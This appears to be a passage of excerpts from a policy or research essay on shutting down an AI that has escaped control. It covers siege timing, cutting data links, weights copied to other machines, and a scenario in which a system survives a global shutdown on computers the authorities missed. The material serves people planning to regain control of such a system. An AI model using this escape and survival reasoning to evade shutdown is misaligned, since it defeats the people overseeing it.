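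Stix and colleagues argue that harm costs more the longer it takes to interrupt. The research they cite on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions makes this plausible, but their own scenarios do not test it. They used one cost estimate for both the severity and the persistence of each scenario, so the two could not vary separately.

They also warn that people may be unable to identify when they lost control. Barnett similarly finds no clear points of no return and advises governments to act before the signals are clear.

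Waiting to cut the data links therefore favours the AI in almost every case. The authorities gain some certainty by waiting, but the system may spread or make more people dependent on it in the meantime.

After that, a longer siege helps the besieger if the AI has no copies elsewhere, because the site uses up its fuel, the staff grow tired and customers find other services. If a copy is running elsewhere, the siege keeps the authorities occupied while that copy continues to work.

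Some people who study AI risk fear that even a worldwide shutdown could come too late. In their scenario, governments unplug every server they know about but take months to secure the rest, and a very capable system survives on a few computers they missed. The shutdown also switches off the trustworthy AI systems that might have helped find it. This is conjecture, and it assumes that a system could do a great deal with very little computing power.

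Barnett and colleagues judge that shutting down an AI confined to data centers is technically fairly straightforward, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers.

The authorities would probably not know which situation they were in. Some of the best evidence might be in the refuge's records, which could show whether the weights had ever left. In Operation Crimp, the Americans gained more from the papers they found in the tunnels than from destroying the tunnels. The chance of recovering such evidence is a reason for the authorities to enter the site sooner than they would based on the fuel calculation alone, if they can do so without heavy casualties.
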